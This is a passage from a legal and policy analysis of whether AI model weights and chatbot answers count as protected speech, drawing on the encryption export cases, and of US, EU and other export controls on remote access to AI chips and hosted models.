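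If a law does restrict speech, courts next ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it depends on what people say. Content-based laws, such as a ban on leaflets about abortion, usually face strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling need and prove that no less restrictive rule would meet it, and most of these laws fail. Content-neutral laws, such as a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m., face intermediate scrutiny. Many of them survive, because the government needs only an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

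Courts are also suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. A licensing official can stop words from ever appearing, whereas a law that punishes speech afterwards lets a jury hear the words and judge them. Applicants may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the official. An export licence is permission in advance, so requiring one is a prior restraint if the export is speech.

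### A book and a floppy disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and terrorists could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several strong encryption methods. The department said the book was in the public domain and he could send it anywhere, but he would need a licence to export a floppy disk holding the same code. Karn (2000) criticised this distinction in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, since people abroad could type in the code from the book.

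Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey in Washington ruled for the government. Richey assumed the code was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the government was controlling what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. He also thought judges should not second-guess the president on whether exporting the disk would harm national security.

*Federal Courts Split on Encryption*, a trade report on the ruling, quotes a Villanova University law professor who called the ruling "perfunctory". That criticism seems fair, because even under intermediate scrutiny a restriction has to do some good, and under this one foreign readers could still buy the book and copy out the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the government had by then moved most encryption controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

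### Four pages of source code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a political argument. The US government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short code of fixed length, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. Bernstein wanted to publish the source code, a paper about the program, and instructions in English that translated the code almost line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper.

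Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. The government appealed, and in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of the three judges sided with him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that programmers write source code for people as well as computers to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a machine, but Fletcher did not accept that words lose protection because they have some practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech.

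She then found two faults in the licensing scheme. First, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which she considered barely a limit. Second, the agency had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. Appeals within the agency only had to finish in "a reasonable time", and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

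The government could not defend the scheme by saying that it affected only exports. Fletcher explained that the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, so it did not matter whether foreigners had a right to listen. The rules also treated posting code on the internet as an export unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it, so they restricted what Americans could tell one another.

Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she left open whether object code has any protection. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought most people wanted encryption code to encrypt things, not to read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work. Nelson's argument is stronger for model weights than it was for Snuffle, because almost everyone who downloads weights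 wants to run them.

### A law professor's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but required a licence for the electronic version if it included the controlled software.

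In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously rejected a trial judge's ruling that the source code at issue was too functional to count as speech. They compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function still mattered, but only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

The judges thought intermediate scrutiny was the right test. They accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would actually reduce them. The record did not settle this, and Commerce had just rewritten the rules, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court.

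### Why nobody got a final answer

The Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, had published the new rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, on 14 January 2000. The rules let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without a review, provided they told the bureau where they had posted the code or sent it a copy. Exporters had to do this only once and could do it by email. The bureau said the change partly reflected the growth of open-source software.

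Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot after getting nearly everything he wanted. Bernstein's victory had already lost its legal force because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges had agreed to rehear the case and withdrawn the 1999 opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the judges could rehear the case, and the court sent it back in April 2000.

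Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too burdensome. At a hearing in 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told the judge that officials did not want an email every time researchers changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case in 2003 based on such assurances, without ruling on whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement", according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

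*Junger* is therefore the only one of the three appeals rulings on encryption code that still binds other courts, and only in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. It held that source code is speech but did not decide whether the government may require a licence to export it. Judges may still find Fletcher's opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Programs that work at once

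Later judges have accepted that code can be speech but have been more willing to restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order to take this one down. People could use the program without reading or understanding it, and the court reasoned that the copyright law targeted what the program did, not what it told people.

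In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a broader challenge to the same copyright law. A computer science professor and an inventor had argued that the law's ban on breaking digital locks was a prior restraint and restricted too much lawful speech. They had dropped the claims about their own projects and asked the court to strike down the provisions entirely, which is much harder to win.

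The case of Defense Distributed, a Texas company, is closer to AI because it involved export law and files that anyone could download. In 2013 the company posted instructions for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down because it might have exported military technical data without permission. The company sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to let it put the files back online while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would only delay the company if it won, but any files it posted in the meantime would stay online forever even if it lost.

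A judge could say the same about model weights. The Trump administration settled with the company in 2018, several states sued to block the settlement, and Commerce eventually took over most of the controls. The dispute led to the rule that keeps ready-to-print gun files under the EAR even after publication.

### Are weights speech?

Fletcher protected source code because people read it, but nobody reads a file of a trillion numbers to learn what its author thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. Strictly, the instructions are in the model's program, and the weights are numbers that the program uses. The comparison with source code still favours the government, because weights are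 even further from human language than object code, whose protection Fletcher left undecided.

A developer could answer that people cannot read a music file either, yet the First Amendment protects it because a computer can turn its numbers into a song. But a song sounds the same each time and somebody chose every note, whereas a weight file produces different text for every prompt, and its developers have no particular message in mind for most of that text.

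A better argument is that weights are research results, like a table of measurements. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of doctors' prescription records, the Supreme Court described creating and sharing information as speech. Researchers study published weights to learn how models represent facts or why they refuse requests, and they compare one laboratory's weights with another's. A university that wanted to post a small model alongside a paper about how the model works internally could present much the same kind of expert evidence as Bernstein.

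An essay in Lawfare, a national-security law site, goes further, arguing that language models are close to "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so rules about them should face strict scrutiny. That argument relies too heavily on the models' origins in expression. A letter-sorting machine handles only expression, but a rule about its motor would not regulate the letters.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite position. It argues that a law on dangerous weights regulates what the weights do, since they generally express nothing, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. *Corley* and Judge Richey's ruling support the claim about source code. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion weighs against it, and the court in *Junger* did not decide the question.

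Courts would most likely give weights some protection when a developer publishes them and very little when it sells them privately. Sending a file to one foreign bank under a confidentiality agreement looks like supplying equipment, while a ban on posting the same file publicly resembles the rules that Bernstein challenged. Courts would probably treat a threshold based on training computation, such as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, because the threshold applies regardless of the opinions a model expresses.

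### Are answers speech?

A model's answers look much more like speech, because people read them, but it is hard to identify the speaker. The user asks the question but does not write the reply, and the developer trains the model without knowing what it will write. Salib, a law professor, therefore argues that an answer is nobody's protected speech, just as a child's remarks are not her parents' speech. He does accept that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to activities and tools that help people speak or listen, and a chatbot can help with both.

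In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment fully protects AI models' answers. He relies first on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. He also compares developers to editors, because they choose the training data and decide what a model should refuse. The Supreme Court protected similar choices by social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The comparison is strongest where a developer has deliberately shaped a model's answers on a subject, such as medical advice, and weakest where an answer surprises the developer.

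The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of them, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed.

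But Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her ruling. That ruling was an early decision by one trial judge about a claim for damages, so it is little guide to how courts would treat a government order that blocks answers in advance.

If a model's answers are speech, the wording of a BIS control matters. An order to block explanations of how to develop hacking tools is content-based because it depends on the subject of the answer. Courts have nevertheless accepted narrow controls on technical help for foreigners. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which concerned American know-how for making missile parts, the Ninth Circuit avoided a free-speech problem by reading the arms-export law to cover only technical data directly related to specific military items. A similarly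 narrow control on a model's answers could probably survive. A ban on every answer to every foreigner could not rely on *Edler*, because the ban would also cover recipes and translations.

### Who has a right to use the model?

The programmer in Nairobi has almost no First Amendment claim of her own. In a 2020 case about conditions on American aid money, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same principle applies to foreign individuals abroad. If she moves to Ohio to study, her claim becomes stronger, because the Court has long recognised that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech.

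An American provider may still have a right to speak to a user who is in Kenya. Fletcher's reasoning about Bernstein would apply to a developer only if the model's answers count as the developer's speech, and Salib argues that they do not.

Americans who lose access to a model because of an order aimed at foreigners can rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened Americans' right to receive the material, not because of any rights the foreign publishers had.

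In June 2026 Americans faced a heavier burden than Lamont in one way, since they could not get Fable 5 back by returning a card. But the government's role was less direct, because the Post Office held Lamont's mail itself, while Commerce restricted only foreign persons and Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. The government would call the effect on Americans incidental, and users would answer that it was predictable because Anthropic could not quickly check their nationality.

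The government could also point out that Americans still had other models. That helps under intermediate scrutiny, which considers whether people have other ways to communicate, but it helps less if the control is a prior restraint. Fletcher observed that economists could write without equations, but that would not justify requiring economists to get a licence to use equations.

### How far courts trust security claims

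Judges usually defer to the government on national security, even when speech is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to help two foreign groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations by teaching them to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could forbid this, although it applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. It accepted official judgments that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence.

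The law in *Holder* covered only help given to listed groups or coordinated with them, and people could still speak independently in the groups' favour. The ruling is therefore good support for banning a provider from serving a named military-intelligence unit, but weak support for cutting off a translator in Jakarta whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of their videos. It did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

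The government would cite *TikTok* to defend an access order that aims to stop foreign spies from using a model to hack. The comparison is limited because Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and gave the company a way to keep operating. Commerce acted against Anthropic by a letter that the public could read only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review notes. A court would also ask whether the order did any good, as the *Junger* judges required. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities would be important evidence on that question.

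The government must meet a much harder test when a restriction is a true prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices whose votes decided the case wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin nevertheless barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A model's working instructions for a biological weapon might meet the Pentagon Papers test, but a list of old software bugs would not.

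### What a lawful licence would need

Vagle argues that any licensing scheme for model weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If a court later decides that they are, it could strike down a scheme without those protections. Vagle's argument is stronger than the likely reply that models are products, and that nobody considers it censorship to require official approval for cars and drugs. Even if that reply is right, the safeguards will only have added some time and paperwork for the government.

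The main model for such safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and to go to court and prove its case, and it required prompt review by a judge. *Bernstein* also drew on other Supreme Court cases that require officials to apply real criteria, because an official who can refuse permission for any reason can punish critics.

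That risk has already arisen with export controls. Fletcher cited a 1996 report in which software companies said they avoided complaining about the rules because they were at the mercy of the officials who ran them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, which supported the encryption challenges, calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them without clear standards. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes a similar complaint about the government's power to sanction AI companies.

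A licence requirement for publishing weights could name the abilities that trigger it, such as breaking into a hardened network without human help, and the test used to measure them. BIS would have a fixed period to decide, perhaps 30 days. If it refused, it would have to defend the refusal before a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private. The present system falls well short of this, since BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and Congress has exempted its ECRA decisions from most ordinary court review.

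Film licensing is an imperfect model because a cinema can stop showing a film, but nobody can recall published weights. If a rule allowed publication whenever BIS missed its deadline, a clerical delay could lead to a mistaken release that can't be undone. The scheme could instead require BIS to ask a judge for a short extension and explain why it needs one.

The government might not need every safeguard in *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without going to court each time it refused one, because the rule applied to every event regardless of its message. The Court still expected clear standards and a chance for applicants to seek review. A licence that depended only on a model's measured abilities might qualify for the same treatment, but one that depended on the subjects a model would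 discuss probably would not.

A licence would also require developers to hand over test results and other information, which raises a separate free-speech question about forcing companies to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. According to Lawfare, he warned that the developer xAI might still win its challenge.

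The June order met none of the *Freedman* standards. The letter included no test that Anthropic could pass to regain permission, no end date for the restriction, and no promise of a hearing. The government also has less reason to require permission in advance for a hosted model, because the provider can close a suspicious account or withdraw the model after a problem appears.

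## Do the new rules on remote use of chips also reach models?

The new rules mostly do not reach models. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing to Chinese-owned companies. It does not require a licence to use a model hosted in Virginia, but it might affect a developer that sells a model's answers to Chinese companies from a data centre in Singapore. The Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, could go much further. The version that the House passed in January 2026 would let BIS control foreign use of hosted models, while the Senate version is mainly about rented chips.

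### Renting a chip that you cannot buy

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule collapsed. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy a rack of Nvidia processors without a licence, but it could rent an identical rack from a nearby data centre.

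Many Chinese companies have rented remote access to advanced chips abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of them. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, calculates that if reports of China's rentals are right, the rentals could increase the country's supply of advanced computing by about 60 per cent in 2026.

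BIS first tried to deal with chip rentals under its existing rules. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider that would train models for these companies. Providers might also need a licence to use chips they already owned for this training, as might Americans who supported it.

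But the warning applied only if the exporter, provider or supporter knew that the finished model would serve a weapons programme or a military-intelligence user. Part 744 of the EAR already contained those restrictions. A provider that rented chips to a Chinese bank could continue to do so, and cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run. The guidance alerted careful companies to the existing restrictions but did not extend them.

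### What the November rule requires

According to Morrison Foerster, the new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them while providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The supplier no longer has to know of any link to weapons or spies for the requirement to apply.

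Compute is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. A data centre can therefore supply up to 758 H100s to Chinese-owned companies without exceeding the limit. Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so about 330 reach the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have been roughly seven times the limit.

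That is a low limit for leading AI laboratories. At the sustained speed used earlier for a leading chip, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered the old control on weights. Tan had suggested that BIS look only at clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, but the limit BIS adopted also affects companies that fine-tune existing models or train smaller ones.

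BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked by their operators to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and adding fast connections between the sites could make them count as linked. It would work better for answering users' prompts, since each site can run its own copy of the model.

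A data centre that later goes over the limit needs a licence for that change of use, even if it got the chips from someone other than the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement either. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content, but section 744.24 does not.

Data centres that were already supplying this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos shown to shoppers and social media users, because it thought they posed less of a threat.

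A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The exemption covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to count its Chinese-owned customers.

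### Controlling the chip's use

The rule controls the end use of the chips, so it avoids the dispute over whether remote use is an export. Renting computing power to Chinese companies triggers the licence requirement, so BIS does not have to show that a customer in China received anything.

BIS could therefore leave its old letters to cloud companies in place. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks the rule "materially narrows" the position in those letters without entirely overturning it. The practical effect is large, but the legal position may have changed very little, because the letters concerned the service a customer receives and the new rule concerns the hardware the provider receives.

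This approach works less well for chips that were already abroad in November. BIS says an operator needs a licence to keep renting them to the same Chinese customer, even if it exports nothing and the rental doesn't change. It says operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that its real leverage is its control over their future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable.

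The rule does not cover chips in American data centres. When a company in Virginia buys chips from an American supplier, nobody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses its Malaysian data centre could therefore try to rent the same kind of chips in Virginia, unless another restriction applies, such as the one on supporting military-intelligence users.

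Tan expected that closing off only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. They have probably preferred foreign data centres so far because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for instance, it can obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. A company training a model it considers secret may not want to risk that.

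### Are a model's answers "compute"?

Suppose an American developer runs its model in Singapore and sells API access to Chinese-owned companies there. If the answers count as compute, the developer has to measure how much it provides. There is a reasonable argument that they do, because a data centre that runs a model to answer a Chinese company's prompts is, in ordinary English, computing for that company. The exemption for recommender systems supports this reading. Those systems spend much of their time running a finished model, so they would have had less need of an exemption if the rule covered only training.

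But the rule's stated aim is to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. Someone who rents a chip decides what it does, whereas an API customer gets text from a model the provider has already trained. BIS has treated chip rental and API access differently before. It described API access to models as "not prohibited" in its conditions for approved foreign data centres, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. The same applied to renting out chips to run a model rather than train one. BIS would have prohibited these only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

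However, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so BIS's earlier usage is a poorer guide than usual to what the drafters meant by "compute". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

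Answers probably do not count towards the limit, but a cautious developer might want to know how close it is. That is easy to calculate for rented chips but hard for an API, where thousands of customers share the same hardware. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese-owned customers would pass the limit once they used about 0.76 per cent of its capacity. The developer would have to find out who owns each customer, then decide whether to count average or peak use. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and this would be a sensible point to raise.

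The rules most clearly affect Chinese models. If a Chinese developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to run its chatbot for users in Indonesia, the data centre is supplying compute to a Chinese company, wherever the users are. The supplier or the data centre would need a licence, because the exemption for recommender systems does not cover chatbots. The rules may therefore limit foreign access to Chinese hosted models more than to American ones.

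### The House bill

In the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act, supporters talked mainly about rented chips. Representative Bill Huizenga said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill, H.R. 2683, is much broader. As printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would add remote access to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so BIS could require licences for it.

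The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The programmer in Nairobi fits this definition easily. She is a foreign person using the internet to reach a model in Virginia. The definition expressly includes access through a cloud computing service, and IAPS reads it as covering finished software that customers use online, which weakens any argument by a developer that she has access to a service and not to the weights. The Kenyan student in Ohio fits it too, because she only has to be somewhere other than where the model is, even if both are in the United States.

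Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition lists no countries. A court would normally follow the text, so BIS could reach a translator in Jakarta once the Secretary had decided that use of the model was risky enough.

The model must still be an item that BIS can control. Closed weights probably qualify as technology, and the House text does not require them to be on the control list. But the bill would not by itself require anyone to apply for a licence. Because the old entry for weights is gone, BIS would first have to write a rule, add an entry to the list or send an is-informed letter. The bill adds remote access to ECRA's paragraph on individual notices, so under the bill a letter like the one Anthropic received could clearly have covered ordinary use of its models. The bill does not change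 section 4817, on emerging technology, which was the other ground Commerce cited in June.

BIS might not need to treat the model as the item to control access to it. The chips that run the model are on the control list, and a person who sends a prompt makes them compute, so BIS could argue that every user of a hosted model has remote access to the chips. That stretches the word "access", since a subscriber cannot choose what the chips run, but the House definition does not clearly rule it out.

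The bill has few safeguards against such a broad use. BIS would have to tell two congressional committees what risk a planned regulation addresses, how it would work and how it might affect the economy, but the committees would have no power to stop it.

### The Senate bill

According to IAPS, the Senate's version, S. 3519, is narrower in three ways. It covers only items on the control list. It applies only if the user is a "foreign person of concern", which means the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, a company located or headquartered there, or a person under their jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau also count. And it covers only access through "infrastructure as a service", a term that the National Institute of Standards and Technology uses for renting basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose.

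A hosted model fails at least two of these tests for almost all users. The control list has no entry for general-purpose models, and a chatbot does not count as infrastructure because users cannot load their own software onto it. The programmer in Nairobi is also not a person of concern.

| Use | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Licence needed for the chips | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
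| It rents the same chips in Virginia | Not covered | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
| It buys answers from a model hosted in Virginia | Not covered | BIS could require a licence | Probably not covered |
| A Kenyan programmer buys the same answers | Not covered | BIS could require a licence | Not covered |

IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow, because a Chinese laboratory could train a model through a managed service without renting the chips directly. It recommends adding services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The first three verbs close that gap. "Operate" could cover more than IAPS intends, because a customer who calls a model through an API might be said to operate it, and the model runs on chips that are on the control list. Deleting "operate", or limiting it to models that the customer supplies, would limit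 the bill to computing.

IAPS does not oppose giving BIS power over hosted models. It argues that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not control, so officials no longer rely on provisions poorly suited to models. That would be better than the House text, which grants the power with little detail about its limits.

The Senate does not appear to have voted on either version. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, so the sponsors may have to start a third time. The November rule may weaken the bill's support, because it deals with the foreign rentals that members complained about most.

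### Checking customers

Any control on remote use depends on knowing who the user is. In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American providers of rented computing, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. The proposal rested on IEEPA and on an executive order about foreign hackers that President Trump signed in January 2021. In 2025 he revoked the Biden order that had called for the reports on training. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

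Even if finalized, the rule would have missed most users of hosted models. It defined the covered services as ones on which customers can run software that the provider has not chosen in advance, which an ordinary chatbot does not allow. An AI agent that gives users a virtual machine to run any code they like might have qualified.

BIS has since added customer checks to its chip controls instead. For H200s sold to China, the conditions printed in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the buyer to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This is difficult when a customer hides behind shell companies, but a provider can often look up who owns a company, whereas the June order depended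 on the citizenship of every person with an account.

### Cost and lost customers

Tan sets out several objections to controls on cloud computing. Providers would bear most of the cost of vetting customers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found BIS already stretched in enforcing its controls on hardware. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia might choose Chinese chips because they are less trouble. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also warns that American companies could lose market share abroad. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, and American agencies might no longer be able to see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

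Some of these problems are smaller than they look, at least for now. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers are very short of AI chips to export, so a data centre in Malaysia that wants to replace its Nvidia hardware may have to wait. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a leading model. That is a reason for a higher threshold than the one BIS chose, but many modest rentals can still add up to the figure IAPS gives.

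The objection about lost customers is stronger for hosted models than for chips. A data centre needs months to replace its processors, but a software company in Jakarta can often switch to another provider's API in an afternoon, or download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on rented machines. A licence requirement for all foreigners would give even those who pose no danger a reason to switch. The same requirement would be easier to defend for an ability that only American models have, such as a particular hacking skill.

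## How do the EU, the UK and China treat access to hosted software?

Since late November 2025, EU sanctions have explicitly prohibited businesses bound by EU law from giving the Russian government or Russian companies access to AI models, including hosted ones. Ordinary export controls in the EU, the UK and China mainly concern transfers of goods, software and technology, and probably do not cover a foreigner who only sends prompts to a model and reads the answers.

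### What counts as an export from the EU

The EU has one law on civilian items with military uses, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the dual-use regulation. National authorities issue the licences. Under Article 2, an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, as well as "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU.

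The words "making available" go further than the American definition, which requires an "actual" shipment or transmission. If a French developer puts a weight file on a private download page for a partner in Nairobi, it has arguably exported the file before the partner downloads it. The words fit API access less well, because the regulation refers to making the software or technology itself available, and a subscriber gets only answers. A lawyer could still argue that the developer makes its model available to API users in the everyday sense.

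The regulation's preamble, written in 2021, calls for "harmonised interpretations" on sending software and technology to a cloud, but companies were still waiting for them in 2025. That year AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, asked the Commission in its position paper *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025) to explain what an export is in the cloud and who the exporter is. It had made a similar request in 2021. *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), published in October by the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, would not treat the use of hosted software as an export as long as the user could not download the software or reach its underlying code.

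Some members of both groups would benefit from that answer, and a national authority or court could disagree with it. But it fits the wording of the regulation, and Global Sanctions' *Export controls*, a practitioner guide, describes it as the general view. BIS took the same position in its 2014 letter on online stores.

The disagreement has little effect on AI models today, because exporters normally need a licence only for items on the EU's control list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) updated the list, which has no entry specifically for model weights. A national authority can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. The grounds for doing so mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military use in countries under an arms embargo, so they would not support an order covering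 every foreigner.

EU law also has no general deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can show its weights to a Kenyan employee there without exporting them to Kenya. The nearest equivalent is a control on technical help for visitors from outside the EU. It applies only when the help concerns listed items and the provider knows, or has been warned by an authority, that the items may be used for one of those weapons or military purposes.

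### The EU ban on AI services for Russia

On 23 October 2025, the EU added AI to the list of services banned by Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, which contains most of the EU's trade sanctions on Russia. The new entry, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025), covers AI services that give customers access to models, or to platforms for training, adapting and running them. The Council's stated reason is that such services improve Russia's technological capabilities.

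The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of official answers to companies' questions, confirms that this includes hosted models. It describes a provider that hosts a model and lets customers use it, often through an API, for tasks such as answering questions, creating images, translating, transcribing speech and writing code. A Russian furniture maker therefore cannot use a French company's model to translate its catalogue, even though the task is harmless. The American ban on cloud software for Russia is narrower. It covers business management and design software, but probably not an ordinary chatbot.

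A companion entry bans high-performance computing services, including the rental of graphics chips. It sets no minimum amount, unlike the American rule of November 2026, so an EU provider may not rent a Russian company even one virtual machine that runs on such chips.

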